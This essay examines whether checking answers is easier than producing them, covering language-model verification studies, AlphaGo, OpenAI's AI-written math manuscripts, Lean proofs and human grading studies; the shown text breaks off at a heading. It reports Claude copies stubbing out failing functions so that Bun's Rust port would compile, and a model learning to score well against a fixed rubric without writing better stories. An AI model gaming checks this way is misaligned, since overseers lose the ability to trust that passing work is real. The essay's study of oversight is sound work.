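Wentworth puts the chance that P = NP at only 10–15%, but he argues that most real problems are outside NP altogether. His example is choosing the refrigerator that is best for him according to his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, he would need an exact test that a refrigerator passes if and only if it is the best for him. He says he wouldn't know how to write one even if he had a perfect simulation of himself to experiment on, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long run.

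A certificate doesn't help a buyer decide which refrigerator is best for him. An AI system could give him a mathematical proof that a certain one was, but the proof would have to start from assumptions about his values. He could follow every step and still not know whether those assumptions were right.

Another reader replied that picking the best refrigerator for Wentworth isn't a problem in the computer scientist's sense at all, let alone a hard one. Computer scientists believe that some exactly stated problems are outside NP, such as counting the ways to make a given logical formula true. The method is easy to describe (try every combination and keep a tally), although it may take longer than the age of the universe. No one can describe a calculation of any length that picks the best refrigerator for him. Although the reply is right, it makes his difficulty worse, because a faster computer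 or a powerful prover could help with the counting problem but not with his choice.

Simon had drawn a similar distinction in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). A problem is well structured to the extent that it has certain features, the first of which is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply that criterion. Structure is therefore a matter of degree, and parts of the refrigerator problem are well structured. The buyer can measure whether a refrigerator fits the gap in the kitchen, check that it stays at 4°C and compare electricity bills. A refrigerator that passes these tests may not be the best one, but few buyers need the best. Most only need one that is better than having no refrigerator, and they can check that fairly well.

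Writing an exact criterion can also take as much work as finding the solution. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app. Tools for *formal verification* can prove that a program meets a specification, but the customer has to write the specification in a formal language, and Wentworth thinks that in practice this takes at least as much work as writing the program. It may still be worth doing if a mistake would be expensive or the customer can reuse the specification many times.

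Neither man has measured how often checking is easier. Both argue from examples, which is risky because people tend to delegate jobs whose results they can check, so the delegation they have seen is mostly of favorable cases. Wentworth says his view is testable, but that testing it would take costly research into many different products.

### Comparing the two jobs in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it much easier to compare producing an answer with judging one, because researchers can ask the same model to do each thousands of times. They call the difference in how well the model does the two tasks the *generation–verification gap*.

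The comparison closest to the NP case uses mathematical proofs. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time write solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, judged all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 58% of them correct. When the models judged their own solutions, each consistently agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right, although the reverse was true for a few problems.

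This is a low bar, however. A model that approves everything agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that it got right, so its share of correct judgments equals its share of correct steps. It does better at checking than at solving if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as judges, and many of them, the weaker ones, approved nearly every step. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. By the earlier odds rule, its approval multiplies the odds that a step is correct by only about 1.1.

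Models that were better at solving such problems also tended to be better judges, which suggests that a judge may need some of the skill it is judging. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions, made the mistakes that were easiest to catch and could not identify the mistakes in the two stronger models' work.

Checking an answer can also be easier when the task requires memory rather than search, much as a person who can't recall a name may know it on hearing it. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to name the cure but could still recognize it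 for longer.

The same experiment also produced the opposite result. The researchers trained the models on a changed answer to a factual question. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both the old and the new. They had become better at producing the right answer than at rejecting the wrong one, because they were never trained on sentences stating that the old answer was false. Davidson and colleagues note that real updates usually leave this out too, since an article naming a new prime minister seldom adds that earlier articles are out of date.

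How well a model does also depends on what it has to produce. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out every word that fitted, without working through the problem first. Their answers were given an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out correct words or includes wrong ones. From the smallest to the largest model in one family, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for writing out the set. But when the same models wrote short programs to apply the rule, the programs scored about 0.99. The models found it easier to write a program that checked the words than to check the words themselves, because the question already stated the rule and they only had to restate it as code.

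The models did much worse when they had to write software tests from only a description in ordinary language. Models that were good at judging whether a program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, because they added requirements that weren't in the description. Chen and colleagues also found that models reviewing an answer key were six to seven times better at noticing a wrong entry than a missing one. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but has to generate a missing one to notice that it's absent.

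Even in fiction, which has no exact criterion, models find it easier to pick out a good story than to write one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had small models write several stories from the same prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to ones from a single attempt, and its preference grew as the small models had more stories to choose from. This doesn't require a very good critic, since picking the better of two stories more than half the time is enough to improve on a random choice. Next, the researchers trained a model to write stories that scored well against a fixed list of criteria. Its score climbed steadily as it learned what the judge would accept, but its stories did not get consistently better. When the researchers instead used comparisons between stories and kept adding new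 criteria during training, human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

These experiments don't settle the question for human judges. In most of them the same model proposes and judges the solutions, while a person judging an AI system's work is dealing with a system whose abilities are different and possibly much greater. That person's situation is probably closer to Claude Sonnet 4's when it struggled with the stronger models' mistakes than when it succeeded with its own. But the models mostly judged without the help that Christiano's examples include. A person can ask the author for a clearer explanation, run an experiment, consult someone who has found a flaw, or take time to learn the subject.

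The human annotators in the mathematics study had the official solutions to help them. Checking still took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get an average of an hour and a half to solve each problem. These times don't show that solving is easier than checking, because the contestants are exceptional, many of them fail, and the 500 hours included several rounds of review. To measure the gap between solving and checking in people, researchers would have to time the same mathematicians doing both.

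## Machine-made solutions that people checked afterward

Without such a comparison, the best evidence about people comes from cases where they had to judge a machine's work. Board games are a good first example because their rules are exact and every game ends in a result.

### Two surprising moves in Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had long considered this a bad move so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a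 human would play there was about 1 in 10,000.

One commentator on the English broadcast thought move 37 was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, was surprised too, but on inspection he soon saw how the stone worked with others across the board and called the move beautiful. Others were convinced only as the game went on and the stone proved useful. The move was famous by the time AlphaGo had won.

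The win was weaker evidence that the move was good than it may seem, since a player as strong as AlphaGo can win after an ordinary move or even a poor one. Lee's most famous move also shows how a result can mislead. At move 78 of the fourth game, with AlphaGo ahead, he wedged a stone between two of the program's stones. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called it a divine move. AlphaGo answered badly, and Lee won his only game of the match. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program made its mistake on move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

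Professionals who later studied the position with stronger programs concluded that move 78 should not have worked, because AlphaGo had a reply that would have kept its lead. Experts had admired the move on sight and the result seemed to prove them right, but it depended on AlphaGo's mistake. Lee may still have chosen well, because he was losing and needed a complicated position that his opponent might misread.

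### Chess moves with and without an explanation

A few years later, researchers tried to teach people chess ideas from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which had learned the game by playing against itself without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for patterns of activity associated with choosing one plan over another. They kept the patterns that seemed missing from human play and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Then they tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them too. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

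All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles. This is recognition after explanation, although the explanation consisted of examples rather than words. Four players is a very small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement. The correct answers were also AlphaZero's own choices, so a higher score shows that the grandmasters had learned to find the program's moves, which are probably excellent but nobody has proved are the best.

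Chess players do have proof for positions with seven pieces or fewer. An *endgame table* lists every such position with its result under perfect play. To build one, a computer starts from all the checkmates and works backward. It marks each position from which a player can reach a checkmate in one move, then each position in which every move by the opponent leads to one of those, and so on until it finds no more wins. The remaining positions are draws. A person can check any entry against the entries one move later, but only a computer can check the whole table, because it has hundreds of trillions of entries.

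The longest forced win in chess with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. For most of those moves, a strong player can see no progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of a shorter win of this kind that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Nobody doubts that the moves are correct, and people can recognize each one by looking it up in a table of solved positions, but they have no explanation that would help them with a position outside the table.

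### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some results surprised the people who had posed the questions. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the solution to a problem he and a colleague posed in 2007 was the opposite of what most of them had expected.

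According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument step by step. One of these results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even finding an answer noticeably closer to the best than current methods guarantee is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. The other results had only a written proof, and OpenAI warned that some of those proofs might contain errors.

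A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct claims, or state assumptions more clearly. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

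A paper takes longer to confirm than to refute, because a single wrong sign can invalidate it, while confirming it requires following every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version. The independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on how to publish the results had not endorsed them, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

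Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would help people judge an unchecked manuscript, because a convincing proof is less likely to be correct if the model often produces convincing proofs that are wrong.

### Knowing that a proof is right without understanding it

Even with a Lean proof, experts may be unable to say why a result is true. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people were fairly sure of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture because of its Lean certificate, but that almost no human had understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI system. The paper relied on a strange new construction, and it cited earlier work without saying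 how to get around results that seemed to rule out the approach.

Moshkovitz asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to state what a central part of the proof guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. This is a reasonable way to start learning a difficult argument but a poor way to check one, because the helper might share the author's mistakes. The theorem's correctness rested on the Lean proof, so Moshkovitz could use Astra to look for the idea even though it was unreliable.

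Readers disagree about how well the manuscripts explain the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors relatively well. The writing may not matter to a mathematician who only needs to use a theorem. But mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can apply elsewhere, and so far they have found far fewer such methods in the release than the number of theorems suggests.

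### What a Lean proof leaves people to check

In Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step unless the author has written "sorry", which makes Lean accept the step without proof, or has added the missing fact as an assumption. A reader can have the computer list both.

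A proof that passes Lean's check is very strong evidence for the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to decide whether that statement matches what the mathematicians meant, which is not always obvious. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. Someone who copies a formula from a paper without allowing for this may prove a different claim. In research mathematics the definitions are often long and technical, and a mistake in one changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

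Five physicists had to do this kind of checking in the fall of 2026. On October 26 OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations describing three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each, asks for a proof that the theory exists as exact mathematics and a proof that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on November 10. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

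This division of labor makes sense because the kernel can check a million lines far more reliably than five physicists could, and only people can say which problem they wanted solved. But people may disagree about that. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), denies that it solves half of the Millennium problem. He also rejects OpenAI's description of some accompanying material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. Further computation in Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the theorem should be described.

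A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example from school algebra. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. When *x* is 0, the original expression equals 1 but the factored one equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now had a valid proof, but the proof the user had supplied was still wrong.

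They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to put it into Lean and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. At one point the paper bounds the size of one function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it requires the second function to be smoother. This makes the theorem weaker, and it doesn't establish the paper's bound. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

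Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, so mathematicians should review the proof like any other paper. They do not claim that it is wrong. They also prove that translating faithfully from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this result concerns the worst case, and careful people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

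The mismatch probably matters little to whether the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, believes the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is a problem for readers who want to learn the method, because they will study the paper, and the computer has not checked that version of the proof.

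Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In an earlier case, Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Recognizing this required knowing the literature. Andreas Thom, a coauthor of the 2019 paper, still thought the result was creative, though elementary.

### Porting Bun to a new programming language

Most software has no formal specification, so nobody can prove that it is correct, and programmers run tests instead. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used an AI model to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, between two programming languages, from Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers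 who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because it kept crashing or leaking memory. In Zig, programmers must specify when the program should release each piece of memory. Rust does much of this automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that get it wrong. Sumner could have predicted what a good translation would look like, since he asked for one that followed the old code almost line by line. The translation belongs at the second degree of the scale, which covers solutions that people could have produced with more time. But it added more than a million lines, so he couldn't read all of it before accepting it.

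At the busiest point, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude were working at once. After one copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it wouldn't work, without having seen the first copy's reasoning. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. When he found a recurring fault, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code.

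One such fault appeared when Sumner asked the system to make all the parts compile. Some copies replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. These compiled, but a program full of them would do nothing useful. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The strongest check was a set of tests that Bun's developers had already written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the set had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. At first 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running, since a skipped test would not produce a failure either.

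By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and the team fixed them all. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but did different things. One line performed an action and checked that it had worked. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust drops its equivalent from the version that users receive, so the action happened only in the developers' own version. Another fault came from a temporary number that the translation had left in place. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit.

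Reviewers had looked at all of these lines, and the tests had passed. The faults appeared only when people used Bun in ways the tests didn't cover, so this is a case of recognition after use. The faults were also easy to correct, since a user whose program crashes can report it and go back to the old version. In July, the new version was still only a preview for ordinary users.

The new version was also better in some respects. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes, and in one test its memory use leveled off at about 600 megabytes, while the old version's reached 6.7 gigabytes. Sumner acknowledges that he is an interested party, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, independently confirmed part of his account by checking his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and finding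 the new version of Bun inside. Many people were therefore using it, so a serious fault would probably have come out quickly. Rare faults, including security holes that nobody has tried to exploit, could take much longer to find.

### Research papers without a test to pass

Unlike Bun, a research project usually has no older version to match and no large set of tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers about AI. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the original papers read both results and rejected them. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

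The original authors were unusually well qualified to judge because they had worked on the same questions and knew which experiments would be informative. For the same reason, they may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. Two papers can't show how often such work fails, and controlled studies are a better guide to how far people's verdicts can be trusted. The cases do show that research code can carry out an experiment without errors even if the experiment doesn't answer the question. The authors needed to understand the field to notice this.

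Researchers may be able to test a finding later by building on it, even if no test exists at first. If their experiments work, they have some reason to believe the finding. This is slower than running Bun's tests, and it happens only to papers that somebody considers worth building on.

### When solutions arrive faster than people can check them

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts was hard to judge, partly because of its size. The list of abstracts alone filled about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming. In August 2026, OpenAI had published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs and taken responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Two months later, it described the 722 manuscripts as raw research data.

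Checking 722 manuscripts at two and a half hours each, roughly what the annotators needed for a competition solution, would take one person about 1,800 hours, or 45 weeks of full-time work. Research papers have no official answer to compare them with, so they take far longer, and few people are qualified to read any given one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in number theory and Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

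Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, states the general condition. A research community can keep filtering out bad work only while

cost of checking one paper × number of papers ≤ the community's total capacity for checking

Suppose the researchers in a field can spend 10,000 hours a year on reviewing, and a proper review takes 20 hours. They can review 500 papers a year. If AI tools raise the number of submissions to 5,000, the reviewers must either leave nine out of ten unread or spend only two hours on each. Hurried reviewers will accept more bad papers, so readers can infer less from a paper's acceptance.

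Producing a plausible paper used to take enough time and expertise to keep many bad ones out. Ma argues that AI has weakened this filter without making papers much easier to check. People may fall back on other clues, such as who sent the paper. Bauerschmidt said that if a stranger had emailed him some of OpenAI's texts, he would probably have deleted them. Deleting such emails would save him time but also discard any correct proofs they contained.

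Better AI reviewers would help, though Ma doubts that they will be enough. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better reviewer still has to check each paper separately, and anyone who wants to flood a journal can keep using a cheap, unreliable model. In mathematics, the problem can be partly solved by asking whoever submits a proof to supply a Lean version, which moves much of the work of checking to the producer. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Readers would have had fewer results to deal with and better reasons to believe them, but they would have waited longer for some important results that nobody had yet formalized.

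Bun's tests worked in much the same way. Its developers had spent years writing them, so most of the work of checking the translation was already done, and running them again took little effort. A team that asked an AI system for an entirely new program of the same size would have to write the tests, or let the AI write them and then check those too.

For sciences without an equivalent of Lean, Ma proposes publishing a *blueprint* with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could examine one link at a time, and several reviewers could share the work. Making a good blueprint takes expert judgment, and Ma has so far built only a prototype. An AI system that can write a plausible paper can presumably also draw a plausible blueprint for it. The diagram would save reviewers time only if false links were easier to spot there than in the paper.

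## How well people judge answers they could not have produced

People who review research papers or mathematical proofs often judge work they could not have produced themselves. Psychologists have studied how well people do this by asking weak and strong performers to mark the same answers.

### Weak and strong students marking the same tests

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each received five other students' completed tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and estimated how many questions each test-taker had answered correctly.

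The strong students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose exactly in line with the scores, and 0 that the two were unrelated.) The weak students misjudged each test by about 3.5 questions on average, and the strong students by about 1.8. The weak students had averaged only 9 correct answers, compared with 13 for the whole group, so most of the tests they marked were better than their own. They could tell to some extent which of these were good, but much less well than the strong students could.

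Everyone then looked at their own test again. The strong students raised their estimates of their rank because they had seen how many mistakes other people made. The weak students, who ranked at about the 10th percentile but had put themselves at about the 61st, did not lower theirs. Seeing better answers didn't help them, apparently because they couldn't tell that the answers were better.

The experiment was small, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. The students also gave only a total for each test, so someone who mistook one right answer for a wrong one, and one wrong answer for a right one, would still have got the total right.

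### The statistical objections

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* is known mainly for a different claim, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, which is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Critics object that this pattern can appear even if everyone knows their own ability equally well. Suppose a student who usually gets 8 questions right has a bad day, scores 5 and guesses that they scored 8. The student will look overconfident, and the people with the lowest scores will include many who had a bad day. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People also tend to rate themselves above average. If everyone put themselves at the 65th percentile, the weakest would rate themselves much too high and the strongest too low, even though nobody had assessed their own ability.

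Researchers still disagree about how much of the Dunning-Kruger effect remains after allowing for this. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, found that people mispredicted their own intelligence by similar amounts at every level of intelligence. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this finding probably comes from how the 2020 study recoded people's answers.

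McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ran a more direct test. They gave 151 students and graduates 90 puzzles in which one of two shapes completed a pattern, and asked how confident they were in each choice. The ratings showed how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which a single overall guess can't show. Weak performers' confidence separated the two less well, but they used the information they had equally well and were appropriately less confident than strong performers. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the famous pattern comes almost entirely from the test scores.

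This dispute matters less when people judge someone else's answers. Regression to the mean can make weak students look overconfident about themselves, but it doesn't explain why they were worse at marking other people's tests. Both teams also found that weak performers were worse at telling right answers from wrong. They disagree about whether weak performers monitor themselves badly or have less information to use, but a judge will make mistakes in either case. The lower confidence is encouraging, though, because a judge who knows they are unsure can ask for help.

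### What ten minutes of teaching can do

Kruger and Dunning also tested whether teaching people would make them better judges. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles of a type devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and gave a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to pick which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer in this example is A and 4. The 4 matters because a vowel on its back would break the rule, while the 7 can't break it whatever is on its back.

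Students in the bottom quarter thought they had solved about 5.5 of the ten puzzles, but on average they had solved 0.3. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students about ten minutes of written training in this kind of logic, and asked everyone to mark their own answers as right or wrong. The bottom-quarter students who had received the training correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't.

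This alone doesn't show that they had learned to judge, because a student who got every puzzle wrong could score ten out of ten by rejecting every answer. But students in the top quarter had solved every puzzle, and those who received the training marked 9.9 of their ten answers correctly. The same training therefore led some students to reject wrong answers and others to accept right ones.

This is recognition after explanation, and it worked quickly. But the training also taught the students to solve the puzzles, so by the time they could judge the answers well, they could also have produced them. Ten minutes was enough because the puzzles all depended on one simple piece of logic. Learning to judge Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way would probably take years of study.

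### Deciding whether an argument is a proof

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates who were learning to write proofs to judge four arguments for the same theorem. The theorem was that if the square of a positive whole number *n* is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Only one of the arguments proved it. Fewer than half of the students' first judgments were right, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing.

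One of the faulty arguments proved the theorem's converse, that if *n* is a multiple of 3, then so is its square. This is easy to show, since if *n* = 3*k*, then *n*² = 9*k*² = 3(3*k*²). A student who checks such an argument line by line will find nothing wrong. To notice the mistake, the student has to ask what the argument assumes and what it was supposed to show.

By the end of the interviews, about four in five of the students' judgments were right. The Seldens had only asked the students to reread the arguments and explain what they thought of them, without telling them which were correct. Eight students are too few to give a reliable success rate, but these students seem to have known enough to judge the arguments from the start, and needed prompting to use what they knew.

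### People checking ChatGPT's answers

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany surveyed students and staff three times over six months about how they solved problems with AI (*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, 2026). The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, while the share who said they could check the answer to a difficult problem fell from 86% to 68%.

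These last figures measure what people believed about their own ability, and nobody tested whether they could check an answer. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between surveys, so the fall could be due to changes in who took part. There was no comparison group without AI.

The team measured whether people correctly solved four math problems. In the third survey, 20 of 21 people correctly worked out 20% of 150, but only 11 of 23 solved a problem about how much of each of two products to make. In the survey, 94% thought the answer to this harder problem was correct, and 80% said they could prove it.

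*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues), reports an 80.8-percentage-point gap between belief and accuracy on this problem. That can't be right, because it assumes that only 13% of people solved the problem, when 11 out of 23 did, which is 48%. The corrected gap would be 46 points.

Even the smaller gap is doubtful. Huemmer and colleagues say that they measured accuracy among everyone who tried the problem, but belief only among those who had asked ChatGPT. Only one person had asked ChatGPT about the easiest problem, yet the paper reports that 90.9% of those who asked could prove the answer, so it is unclear whose beliefs the percentages describe. The results show that some people were confident in wrong answers, but not how many or whether ChatGPT was the cause. A better test, which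 Huemmer and colleagues suggest for future research, is to give people AI answers containing deliberate mistakes and see whether they find them.

### Knowing what to ask

The two-product problem also shows why a wrong answer can be hard to reject. Total output can't exceed 100 units, and output of product B can't exceed output of product A by more than 20 units. Each unit of A earns 50 in profit and each unit of B earns 30. Many people answered that the best plan was 80 units of A and 20 of B, for a profit of 4,600. Someone checking this plan would find that it stays within both limits and that the arithmetic is correct.

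The plan is still wrong, because 100 units of A and none of B would earn 5,000. To see this, the judge has to ask how profit would change if one unit of B were replaced with one unit of A. It would rise by 20, so it makes sense to keep swapping until no B is left. Answering the question takes one subtraction, but anyone who thinks to ask it can also solve the problem.

Kruger and Dunning explain their grammar results by arguing that the knowledge that lets someone write a correct sentence also lets them recognize one. They add that this isn't true of every skill. A basketball coach may understand the game well but be unable to dunk, and an art appraiser can judge fine calligraphy without a steady enough hand to produce it.

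How well people can judge an answer therefore depends on why they could not have produced it. The dormitory organizer lacked only the time to try every possible list, and could still check a colleague's list. A judge who lacked knowledge, however, may not know what to look for.

Wentworth thinks people overlook serious faults in most of what they buy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he predicts that if he picked an object in his house at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He missed them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for. Manufacturers then have little reason to fix them. He is pessimistic about delegating alignment research to AI systems for the same reason.

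One reader who learned more about popular products had the opposite experience, finding that most of the surprises were good features that had been easy to overlook. Both accounts could be right, since buyers who don't know what to look for will miss good points as well as bad ones.

People without expertise can still test a specific claim. The owner of a small company may not know which computer security consultant is best, but if one claims to be able to break into the company's network, the owner can ask for a demonstration. But whether something works is only one of the questions that matter. A customer can run a new program and see that it works without knowing to ask whether another programmer could understand the code or change it later.

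Experts can help other people judge answers by writing down the questions they would ask. A house buyer with a surveyor's checklist can look for damp without knowing what causes it. But a checklist covers faults that experts have seen before, and an unanticipated solution may have new ones.

Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, that some checks are easy while others take almost as much skill as doing the work. A student can usually check an integral by differentiating it, which is much easier than finding the integral. But checking a mathematical model of an epidemic requires judging whether its assumptions are reasonable, which is a large part of what makes such a model hard to build.

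Osano proposes that students learn to do a kind of work before delegating it to AI, and delegate only as much as they can check independently. This may be good advice for students, but people who followed it strictly could never ask AI for help with the problems where they need it most. Osano gives no experimental evidence that people must learn to do something before they can judge it, and leaves open whether this is always true or only reflects how universities have taught mathematics.

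### The feeling that an answer makes sense

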